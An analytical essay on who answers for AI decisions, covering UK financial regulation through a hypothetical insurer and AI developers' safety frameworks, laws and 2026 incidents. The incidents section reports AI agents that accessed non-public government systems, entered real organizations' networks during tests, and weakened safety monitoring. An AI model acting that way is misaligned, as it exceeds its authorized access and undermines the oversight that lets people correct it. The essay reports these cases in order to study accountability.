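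Forecasters in a tournament learn within weeks or months whether they were right. A bank's chief information officer may oversee one large migration in a career, and luck will affect how it goes, so it is fairer to judge that executive mainly on the process. Claims decisions are more like the tournament, because an insurer makes thousands of them and can recheck a sample every month. The head of claims could therefore answer for the number of wrongful refusals as well as the steps taken to reduce them, without being blamed for a single unlucky result.

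## Applying named accountability to AI decisions

Regulators who already hold named executives accountable for parts of a firm can either create a senior manager role for AI or hold existing managers accountable for AI in the areas they run. UK regulators have relied on existing managers each time the question has come up since 2022. Most of the debate is now about what those managers must do to avoid a penalty.

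### A senior manager for AI, or AI for every senior manager

The FCA consulted on three options, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. It could prescribe a responsibility for AI that firms must assign to a senior manager, add AI to existing managers' Statements of Responsibilities, or publish guidance on how the duty to take reasonable steps extends to AI. Regulators could go further and create a new senior management function.

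If the regime created a new function for AI, the invented insurer would have to appoint a chief AI officer, whereas a prescribed responsibility would let it add AI to its chief operating officer's duties without hiring anyone.

The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to a 2022 discussion paper thought firms' existing governance and the Senior Managers Regime were sufficient to address the risks of AI. Financial firms have little reason to ask for another regulated post, so this agreement is weak evidence that the existing rules are enough. According to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, the regulators later explained that they read the existing rules as making the chief operations and chief risk functions responsible for technology systems, including AI, and as requiring every senior manager to control the use of AI in their own area.

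The FCA rejects a new function mainly because managers already answer for results, whatever technology produces them. David Geale told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that AI would be "captured under the framework that is already there". When the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, suggested that the chief executive and the chief risk officer would be the main people accountable, he agreed but added that it could be the head of the business unit.

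The regulators also dislike rules that single out particular uses of technology. Jessica Rusu told the same hearing that a regulator might have classed credit decisions as high-risk and kept AI out of them, but the FCA had since seen compelling cases in which AI gave borrowers better outcomes. That is a good argument against banning uses, but a weaker one against naming an executive, which would not restrict what a firm does with AI.

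A better argument is that a chief AI officer at the insurer would probably not control the harm. The head of claims sets the refusal threshold and decides how many people handle appeals, but could answer any question about wrongful refusals by saying that AI was somebody else's job. If the insurer also used AI for pricing, fraud checks and complaints, the AI officer would be accountable for part of the work of almost every department without running any of them.

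### The case for a dedicated role

A dedicated role would help most where nobody looks across departments. If an update made the insurer's shared model slightly worse at claims, fraud detection and complaints, each department might dismiss its small rise in errors as chance. Somebody who saw all three increases would be more likely to suspect the model.

The regime already includes a similar duty. The PRA requires firms to make a senior manager responsible for following its outsourcing rules, even though every department can use outside suppliers. Other senior managers must still check the suppliers they depend on.

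This case is a better argument for a narrow duty than for a powerful new post. The insurer could make one senior manager responsible for keeping a complete list of AI systems, making sure each has an owner in the business, and testing each one after a supplier changes it. The head of claims would still answer for refusals. Geale was responding to a question about a new function, and his reply doesn't cover a duty this limited.

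A prescribed duty would also stop firms from leaving open who is accountable for AI decisions. But it would add a requirement while the government and regulators are trying to halve the regime's burden, and small firms with one or two AI tools would gain little from it. Regulators could reasonably limit the duty to large firms.

### Why lawyers look first at SMF24

Addleshaw Goddard expects that, without a dedicated AI role, attention at many firms will fall on the holder of the chief operations function, senior management function 24 (SMF24), because that person normally runs the technology. The chief risk officer holds SMF4.

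An investigator would also find the chief operating officer, who holds SMF24, first, because that officer's name is on the insurer's contract and in its inventory. The head of claims' decisions about thresholds and staffing were less well documented.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that this would protect other managers. A senior manager's duty covers an area of the business, even when software does some of the work there. The executive responsible for handling insurance claims properly could therefore be responsible for the results of a claims system. The firm thinks such a manager would be unlikely to avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk, so one failure could put several managers under investigation.

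The conduct rules weaken that excuse further. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, senior managers, like other staff, must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A head of claims would struggle to argue that this obligation belongs to IT staff instead.

In principle, the regime avoids the problem of many hands by judging each manager on the steps that manager took. But the regulator needs separate evidence about each one, and may pursue only the manager whose failure is easiest to document. At the insurer, that could be the chief operating officer, even if the head of claims did more to cause the harm.

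Addleshaw Goddard also identifies people the regime doesn't clearly deal with, including software engineers outside the regulated firm and a senior manager who understood the technology better than anyone but ran a different department.

### The Treasury Committee and the opaque model

At the October 2025 hearing, Geale said firms were adopting AI cautiously because "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime". Several committee members doubted that such a person could know enough about the systems. John Grady cited the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter, who argues that even the people who build these systems don't fully know what happens inside them. Chris Coghlan recalled auditing an investment bank's models of complex mortgage-based securities in 2007, a year before the market collapsed, without having "a clue" what was in them. He was fairly sure nobody else at the bank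 knew either, except possibly the mathematicians who built them.

Some in the industry similarly object that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the systems, and Geale had told the committee that not understanding a system is no defense. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) warns that firms risk enforcement if they have no clearly identified senior manager for AI, or if their leaders can't explain how important tools "operate or are controlled".

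It is much harder to explain how a tool works than how the firm controls it. The head of claims may never be able to explain why the model flagged a particular claim, and the supplier may not know either. But the head of claims can explain who chose the threshold, how often staff recheck refusals and what happens when they find mistakes. A regulator can fairly demand those answers from anyone who uses an opaque model. If the supplier's terms made such checks impossible, it might be reasonable to stop using the model to refuse claims.

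The FCA's threat was still untested on AI in October 2025. Grady asked whether any of the witnesses had ever told a firm that its managers were not on top of its AI. Geale said he knew of no such conversation, although the FCA did question larger firms about their plans before they went ahead.

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on January 20, 2026, the Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, and it wanted the major AI and cloud providers to come under the rules for suppliers critical to the financial system. It also gave the FCA until the end of 2026 to publish practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

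People wanted that guidance for different reasons. The committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risk that opaque tools would harm consumers. It also appears to have heard that fear of personal liability was holding back the use of AI. Eight days after the report, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers were asking the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures.

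Members of TheCityUK, a financial trade body, disagreed over how much guidance they wanted, according to its *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*. Some favored non-binding examples of how the rules would apply in particular situations, while others feared that such examples would come to be treated as rules.

### The Mills Review's five levels

The FCA launched its own review, led by Sheldon Mills, in January 2026 and published it on July 6. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 UK adults to consider how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The review's scale of autonomy names each level after the role left to the human (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*; Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026).

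| Level | How the human and the AI divide the work | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | A claims handler asks AI to summarize a file |
| Collaborator | The human and the AI plan and act together | The handler and the AI work through the evidence together |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the human decides | The AI suggests a refusal, and the handler decides whether to refuse |
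| Approver | The AI prepares or starts an action and the human authorizes it | The AI refuses the claim, and a clerk signs off the refusal before it goes out |
| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the human monitors the results | The AI refuses claims alone, and the head of claims watches the figures |

Consultant and Approver are harder to tell apart in practice than in a table. Kirk and colleagues summarize Consultant slightly differently, as a level where the AI leads and the human gives guidance. A firm might tell the FCA that its clerk decides every claim with advice from the AI, but a clerk who has three minutes per file and needs permission to disagree with the AI is actually an Approver.

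Mills concluded that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the Operator, Collaborator and Consultant levels. No respondent argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, and Mills did not recommend a new senior management function. But Mills expected that at the Approver and Observer levels it would become harder to identify the senior manager who is really responsible, and harder for that manager to prove "meaningful human control" and "reasonable steps".

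#### Why the evidence weakens

A senior manager uses records of what they knew, asked and decided to show that they took reasonable steps. When handlers decide claims, each file contains a person's reasons, and the head of claims can show that someone sampled the files and corrected the handlers who made mistakes. At the Approver level, the file may show only that a clerk clicked a button. At the Observer level, no one has considered the claim, so the manager needs evidence about how the whole system performs.

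That evidence goes out of date. Suppose the insurer approves the system in January after a successful pilot, and the supplier updates the model in April and August. When a policyholder challenges a refusal in September, the approval file describes a model that the insurer no longer uses. Even without an update, performance can drift as the claims change, for instance after an unusual run of storms.

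More autonomous systems can also act across several managers' areas. An AI agent might assess a claim, order the repair and answer the policyholder's complaint. If technology staff set the agent's permissions and the claims department set its targets, each manager's Statement of Responsibilities might cover only part of what the agent did.

Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. Executives have always answered for work they delegated. But an insurer that delegates claims to 30 handlers also has 30 people who might object that the threshold is too strict. An executive who replaces the handlers with a system loses those warnings and has to pay for other checks that provide them.

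The evidence doesn't have to get worse, though, because a monthly recheck of 200 refusals could reveal more about wrongful refusals than thousands of handlers' notes would. Mills wanted firms to show results through continuous monitoring, not just a test at launch, and suggested clearer FCA guidance on reasonable steps and better testing tools. Kirk and colleagues advise firms to write down what the person overseeing an AI must do, when they can intervene and whom they should alert. They think a firm is unlikely to satisfy the regime by merely asserting that a human is involved.

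According to Slaughter and May, the Mills review proposed that the FCA develop AI for its own supervisory work to the Consultant and Approver levels, but not the Observer level, so that human supervisors would remain responsible for key decisions. Firms face no such limit, but their managers remain accountable even for model behavior "outside their direct control".

Lawyers mainly took the review to mean that the regime would continue. A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected it to stay as it was, with clarification for autonomous AI. Freshfields noted that Mills also expected pressure on the regime to increase as AI began to act for firms and consumers.

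### The October 2026 paper and its critics

The FCA prepared its promised guidance by asking firms what good practice looks like. In May 2026 it reopened its online consultation on AI, according to Ropes & Gray. It published its paper on good and poor practice on October 19, meeting the Treasury Committee's deadline. The paper drew on the FCA's engagement with firms, its supervisory work and its AI testing programs.

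The paper gives examples and sets no new rules. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to Latham & Watkins's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Wraight writes that the FCA found weak oversight, gaps in monitoring and unclear accountability. The FCA also warned firms against relying too much on AI providers, according to Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

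The paper does not change the reasonable steps test for a named manager, but it makes some failures harder to excuse. For example, if a head of claims has no way to monitor refusals a year after the FCA publicly criticized gaps in monitoring, they can no longer plausibly say that nobody in the industry had thought of the problem. Latham & Watkins advise firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples, keep evidence of how they meet its expectations and review their approach regularly.

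David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the paper "shines little light on regulatory expectations", according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, welcomed it as a reminder that AI is not a "regulatory free pass". The two reactions are compatible, since Bradley endorsed the principle that firms need clear accountability and proper controls, while Rundle wanted to know how much control is enough.

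The head of claims needs an answer to Rundle's question. A manager who rechecks 200 refusals a month wants to know whether the FCA would accept 20 or expect 2,000. The Treasury Committee raised this when it referred to the level of assurance expected from senior managers. The FCA has a reason to avoid fixed numbers, since a manager who knows the minimum may do only that. But it could say what the number should depend on, such as how much a customer loses from a mistake and how easily the customer can reverse it.

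The lack of detail matters more if penalties follow. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expected tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found failings at more than 200 financial companies. According to Latham & Watkins, Rusu (2026) confirmed in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech published the same day as the paper, that the FCA was putting Mills's recommendations into practice.

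#### Guidance on AI agents

On November 24, the FCA added to its guidance with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or use AI agents in finance. The FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Rusu had taken the same position almost a year earlier, saying the FCA would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

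The FCA also acknowledged that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". The Senior Managers Regime applies only to regulated financial firms, so if a general-purpose chatbot leads someone to cancel a good insurance policy, its developer may have no senior manager whom the FCA can question. Mills recommended that the FCA review such tools within three to six months and then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government for wider powers or leave matters as they are.

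### Applying the test to the insurer's executives

A regulator can use the duty of responsibility only if the firm has broken a requirement. One wrongful refusal would probably not prove that the insurer had broken one. Five thousand in a year, with nobody checking refusals for mistakes, would make a much stronger case that it had failed to treat claimants fairly. The table covers a case where the regulator has proved this breach and all four executives are senior managers. A pilot had measured the system's speed and how often it agreed with staff, but nobody had looked at which way the errors went.

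| Executive | Connection to the breach | Best defense | How strong the case looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief operating officer (SMF24) | Bought the system and approved its launch | The pilot went well, and another department decides claims | Arguable |
| Head of claims | Set the threshold, hired one reviewer and received the complaints | The model was opaque, and technology staff said it worked | Strong |
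| Chief risk officer (SMF4) | Accepted 95% agreement as good enough | Reviewing a system is different from running it | Arguable |
| Chief executive | Divided responsibility among the others | Delegated to competent people and heard no warning | Weak, unless a warning arrived |

The head of claims is in the worst position because the missing recheck would have taken little time. At 20 minutes a file, one person could recheck 200 refusals in about 67 hours, which is less than ten working days. The head of claims could say that nobody had suggested a recheck, but the hundreds of complaints that the insurer upheld were a reason to do one. The case would be stronger still if the FCA could show that the head of claims knew the clerk had only three minutes a file.

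For the chief operating officer, much depends on when the regulator thinks the failure happened. Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager who approves a tool after good tests and expert advice has strong arguments in their defence, although it considers the outcome arguable. Under the FCA's guidance, the regulator considers whether the person was "personally culpable", including whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. In the law firm's example, nobody could overcome the limitations that caused the errors, whereas the insurer could have measured wrongful refusals in its pilot and did not. A regulator could argue that a competent chief operating officer would have asked for that figure before letting the system refuse anyone.

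The chief operating officer would have a stronger defense against a charge of poor monitoring after launch. If the responsibilities map assigns claims results to the head of claims, the chief operating officer can say that watching refusals was somebody else's job. That defense would not cover the supplier's model updates, which only technology staff could detect. If nobody tested the system after an update that added 2,000 errors, the chief operating officer would have to explain why.

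Like Abarca, the chief risk officer accepted an assurance without examining its basis. But Abarca personally told TSB's board that the bank could rely on its supplier. The two cases would be closely similar if the chief risk officer told the insurer's board that a 95% agreement rate was safe. If the chief risk officer merely raised no objection, a tribunal might decide that the claims department should have known about its own errors. The key evidence would be whether anyone on the risk staff asked what happened to the other 5% of claimants.

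A regulator would find it hardest to hold the chief executive responsible, because the chief executive made none of the relevant decisions. It would be easier if appeals staff had written to the chief executive in March and nothing had happened by September, or if nobody was senior manager for claims, as was true at two of the 23 insurers in the FCA's 2025 review. In the second case, the chief executive would have to explain why nobody held that role, and the chief operating officer would have more trouble blaming another department.

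These judgments rest on invented facts, and no published UK penalty yet shows how a regulator would apply the test to an executive over AI. Addleshaw Goddard advises managers to find out where their area uses AI, look up those uses in the responsibilities map, set limits on the tools and respond quickly to problems. A head of claims who did this could still pass the test even if some claims were wrongly refused.

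### Singapore and Australia

Singapore and Australia, whose regimes most resemble the UK's, have also built on executives' existing responsibilities. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles for using AI and data analytics in financial decisions. Under these principles, a firm should have an appropriate internal authority approve such uses, and should accept accountability for the models it buys as well as those it builds. In November 2025 the authority proposed more detailed guidelines that would have a firm's board and senior management oversee AI risk.

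Under the 2018 principles, firms should also give people a way to inquire about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and request a review. This would give a refused policyholder a way to question or challenge the insurer's decision, which naming an executive doesn't provide by itself. But like Singapore's accountability guidelines, the principles are not binding law.

Australia relies on binding law that is not specific to AI. Its Financial Accountability Regime replaced the earlier regime for banks in March 2024 and reached insurers and pension funds a year later. The regime lists certain functions, and the executive in charge of any of them is an accountable person. Information technology is on the list, so the insurer's chief operating officer would be covered. The duty to take reasonable steps applies whatever technology is involved.

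The Australian Securities and Investments Commission enforces the regime jointly with the banking and insurance supervisor. In 2024 it reviewed the use of AI at 23 financial firms and found that nearly half had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias. At such a firm, an executive could comply with every internal AI policy without anyone asking whether its AI treated customers fairly.

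## How AI developers assign accountability for their own models

The insurer's supplier may have built the claims system on a general-purpose model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If an update to that model adds 2,000 wrongful refusals a year, some of the people who could explain the increase work for the developer, where the UK's financial regulators have no senior manager to question. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to name an executive responsible for each area of the business, as the UK requires of banks. Developers choose whom to name, usually in a safety framework, a published document on how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release.

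### Who decides on a release

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive shares it with a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to ensure the company follows the policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive can designate somebody else to decide, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* divides the task between two senior posts, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) assigns it to "Executive Officers" or their delegates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not specify a role or committee, although Google (2026) reports elsewhere that a Launch Review forum approves model releases.

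| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who can overrule it | Who oversees it or hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' models being just as risky; otherwise the policy gives them no veto | The board and the trust, after the decision |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | The board | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports |
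| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director; nobody named above the Chief AI Officer | The board, as part of its oversight of compliance |
| Microsoft | Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated | Internal audit and the board |

Anthropic's exception concerns marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic could declare the industry's overall risk unacceptably high and still go ahead. The directors and trustees would then have approved the choice and could not later claim that they weren't consulted. The trust can also impose consequences indirectly,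 because it elects a majority of the board, as Fortune reported in October 2026.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster" a release, because the people it advises appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The board is a stronger check. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks.

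The two bodies overlap, however. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He has the inside knowledge an overseer needs but may be less independent than someone who never worked there.

Google DeepMind describes its governance in one paragraph, stating that it has clearly defined responsibilities at every level. A member of GovAI objects, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that the paragraph does not explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Launch Review forum only partly settles these questions. If a release went wrong, the forum's members could each say that the forum had decided, as members of the insurer's committee could.

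Meta comes closest to naming individuals, but its framework is inconsistent. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. After a failure, each could cite one of these passages to argue that the other was responsible.

Microsoft's framework makes the same Executive Officers, or their delegates, responsible for checking that staff assessed the model in good faith. Unlike the UK's banking regime, it does not specify whether the officer or the delegate would have to explain a bad release. It does specify that the Chief Responsible AI Officer must review changes to the framework's practices. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists Natasha Crampton in that role.

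### What the named people answer for

These executives have much better information than the insurer's chief operating officer. They receive test results and risk assessments before a model is released, and they can delay the release or demand more safeguards. They therefore meet two of the three conditions for being accountable in practice, because they can see the risk and change the decision.

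The third condition, consequences, is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI promise corrective action for confirmed violations of the policy. None of the five companies says what happens to an executive who follows the procedure but misjudges the risk. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

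The frameworks also cover only extreme harm. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a model that became worse at reading claims files would fall far below that level. The supplier could complain to the developer, but it would not learn from any of these frameworks which executive is accountable.

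A named post can also disappear. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article. The company's governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. Spreading the work could bring safety expertise closer to the engineers, but after a failure, more managers could say that another group was responsible.

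### What the EU and California require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers such models may pose, and the code divides the work into four parts:

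- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks that the process works and reports to the overseers.

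A company that arranges its work this way, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the commitment. Companies may choose a different structure. Under the code's structure, the insurer's head of claims would be the owner and its chief risk officer the monitor. Signatories also promise to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Signing the code has not made companies more open about who is accountable. Google signed it, but Google DeepMind's paragraph on governance closely follows the code's general wording and identifies no one. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 but has published the titles of two accountable officers. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a fuller framework than the one they publish, so the regulator may know more than the public.

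OpenAI has publicly named OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This identifies which company would be liable, but not which executive would have to explain a decision.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows it, but the company does not have to name anyone responsible. The attorney general can seek penalties from the company of up to $1 million per violation.

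SB 53 gives more specific protection to employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer accused in it.

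In California, if an employee sues and shows that reporting a problem contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The executive who should have dealt with the problem faces no such burden. In 2015, the UK dropped a rule that reversed the burden of proof for bank executives.

The companies' internal reporting channels handle complaints about the person in charge differently. Anthropic gives staff a choice of recipients, at least one of whom must be a board member when the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Meta is still developing its protocol but plans to send every report to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others, so an employee who thought the Director had hidden a test result would have reason to hesitate before reporting it.

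### The incidents of 2026

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had taken unauthorized actions. Their accounts show what companies explain when the law does not require them to name the person responsible.

In September, OpenAI published six cases of agents going rogue, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the last four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

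In June, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs reached parts of an Australian website that the government says were not public. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI and the government accept that there is no evidence the agent accessed patients' records, but they disagree about what else it did. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September.

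Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models taking cybersecurity tests had entered real organizations' systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

| Account | Cause given | Who answered in public | Who learned of it, and when | What changed |
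|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published cases | Varied; for two later cases OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation | The company | The public, months after most of them happened | A disclosure framework and a new internal process for reporting safety issues |
| Medicare portal | An agent acted without authorization during research | The company; Albanese complained to chief executive Sam Altman | The Australian government, 84 days later | The Australian government began planning tighter rules for AI |
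| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | A misconfiguration, and models that discounted signs that the systems were real | The company | The public, from July 30 | Anthropic published its assessment of the models' behavior |

Anthropic's account covers the causes most fully because it includes a human mistake as well as the models' behavior. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and found no attempt at concealment. But the word "misconfiguration" doesn't identify who should have checked the connection before the tests began or who could have stopped the tests. Knowing that matters more for preventing a repeat than knowing which engineer entered the wrong setting.

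In the Medicare case, the 84-day delay is as important as the breach. OpenAI may have taken most of that time to notice what the agent had done, or it may have known early and taken weeks to decide whether to tell the Australian government. The first would be a monitoring failure and the second a disclosure failure, and different executives would probably be responsible for each. OpenAI's governance framework describes teams that investigate incidents and then consider whether to report them or contact anyone outside, but it does not identify who makes that decision.

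California's law would probably not have forced a quicker answer. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. Any report would have gone to a state agency and might not have reached the Australian government.

Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Prime Minister Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed at how long disclosure had taken. The article also reports that three other government systems might have been compromised. A chief executive can apologize for the company, but a prime minister can't see whether anyone below the chief executive is also held accountable.

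The Australian government's delays are easier to examine than what happened inside OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to trace delays and worries within the government. Australia's freedom of information law covers government agencies but not private companies, so outsiders have no similar right to see OpenAI's messages.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the new internal process for staff to report problems that OpenAI was introducing in September. If the process gives each report an owner and a deadline, the next delay should be easier to explain. On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported. OpenAI admitted that it could not fully explain why. That admission is more useful than a confident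 but wrong explanation, but an executive could still say who allowed the agents to change the monitoring and who has to find the cause.

### Whether an outside body can get answers

Anthropic's policy requires an external review when both the model can largely automate AI research and the company has removed so much from its public risk report that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. The company selects them, but the trust must approve the choice.

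On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

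METR reached this judgment partly because it saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. They led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In Bovens's terms, METR could question the company and pass judgment but could not penalize it. Any consequences would have to come from the board, the trust, regulators or customers. Still, Anthropic let METR see evidence that counted against the company, and METR published an unfavorable conclusion.

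A dispute at OpenAI in the same month was over what employees may tell such a body. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

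The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

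Both sides could be partly right. A company has to control who shares sensitive material, and evaluators depend on companies trusting them with it. But the rules that protect this material can also stop an evaluator from hearing what managers would rather keep quiet. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conversations before, and most of that evidence is in OpenAI's hands.

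SB 53 may offer the researchers little help because it does not protect disclosures to private evaluators. An employee who took the same concern to the attorney general would have a stronger claim if it met the law's other conditions. The law therefore gives staff less protection when they report a technical problem to METR, which is often better equipped than a prosecutor to understand it. Legislators could close this gap by protecting disclosures to approved evaluators, with rules on confidential material.

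### Accounts that leave out names

Developers have a legitimate reason not to name the engineer behind an incident. In aviation, under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, investigators examine accidents only to prevent further ones and do not assign blame. The United States also runs a confidential reporting system through NASA. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although accidents and crimes are excluded, so safety staff learn about errors that pilots would otherwise have kept to themselves.

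Software companies borrowed the idea of a just culture. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, then a senior engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, argued that engineers who expect punishment will hide details that others need to prevent a repeat. He wanted them to describe what they did, what they knew and why it made sense at the time. On this view, engineers are still accountable because they must explain fully to colleagues what happened and help fix the problem.

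The argument applies well to AI incidents. If Anthropic had publicly named whoever set up its tests, that person could have become a moral crumple zone, and colleagues might have been slower to report the next mistake. The decisions that allowed a single wrong setting to expose real systems would have received less attention.

Critics accept much of this but object to a blanket amnesty. The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), thought that a culture without any blame was neither feasible nor desirable, because staff need to see that reckless conduct has consequences. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that once a hospital has a sound rule, such as washing hands, and has made it easy to follow, it should penalize staff who repeatedly ignore it. Thompson's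 complaint about the September 11 commission also applies here.

Inside a company, colleagues who read a blameless review know who did what and can question them, and a good review assigns each repair to somebody. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book on running large computer systems, includes a sample review that lists an owner for every follow-up task. When a public account omits the engineer's name, the position responsible and the owner of the repair, outsiders don't know whom to question.

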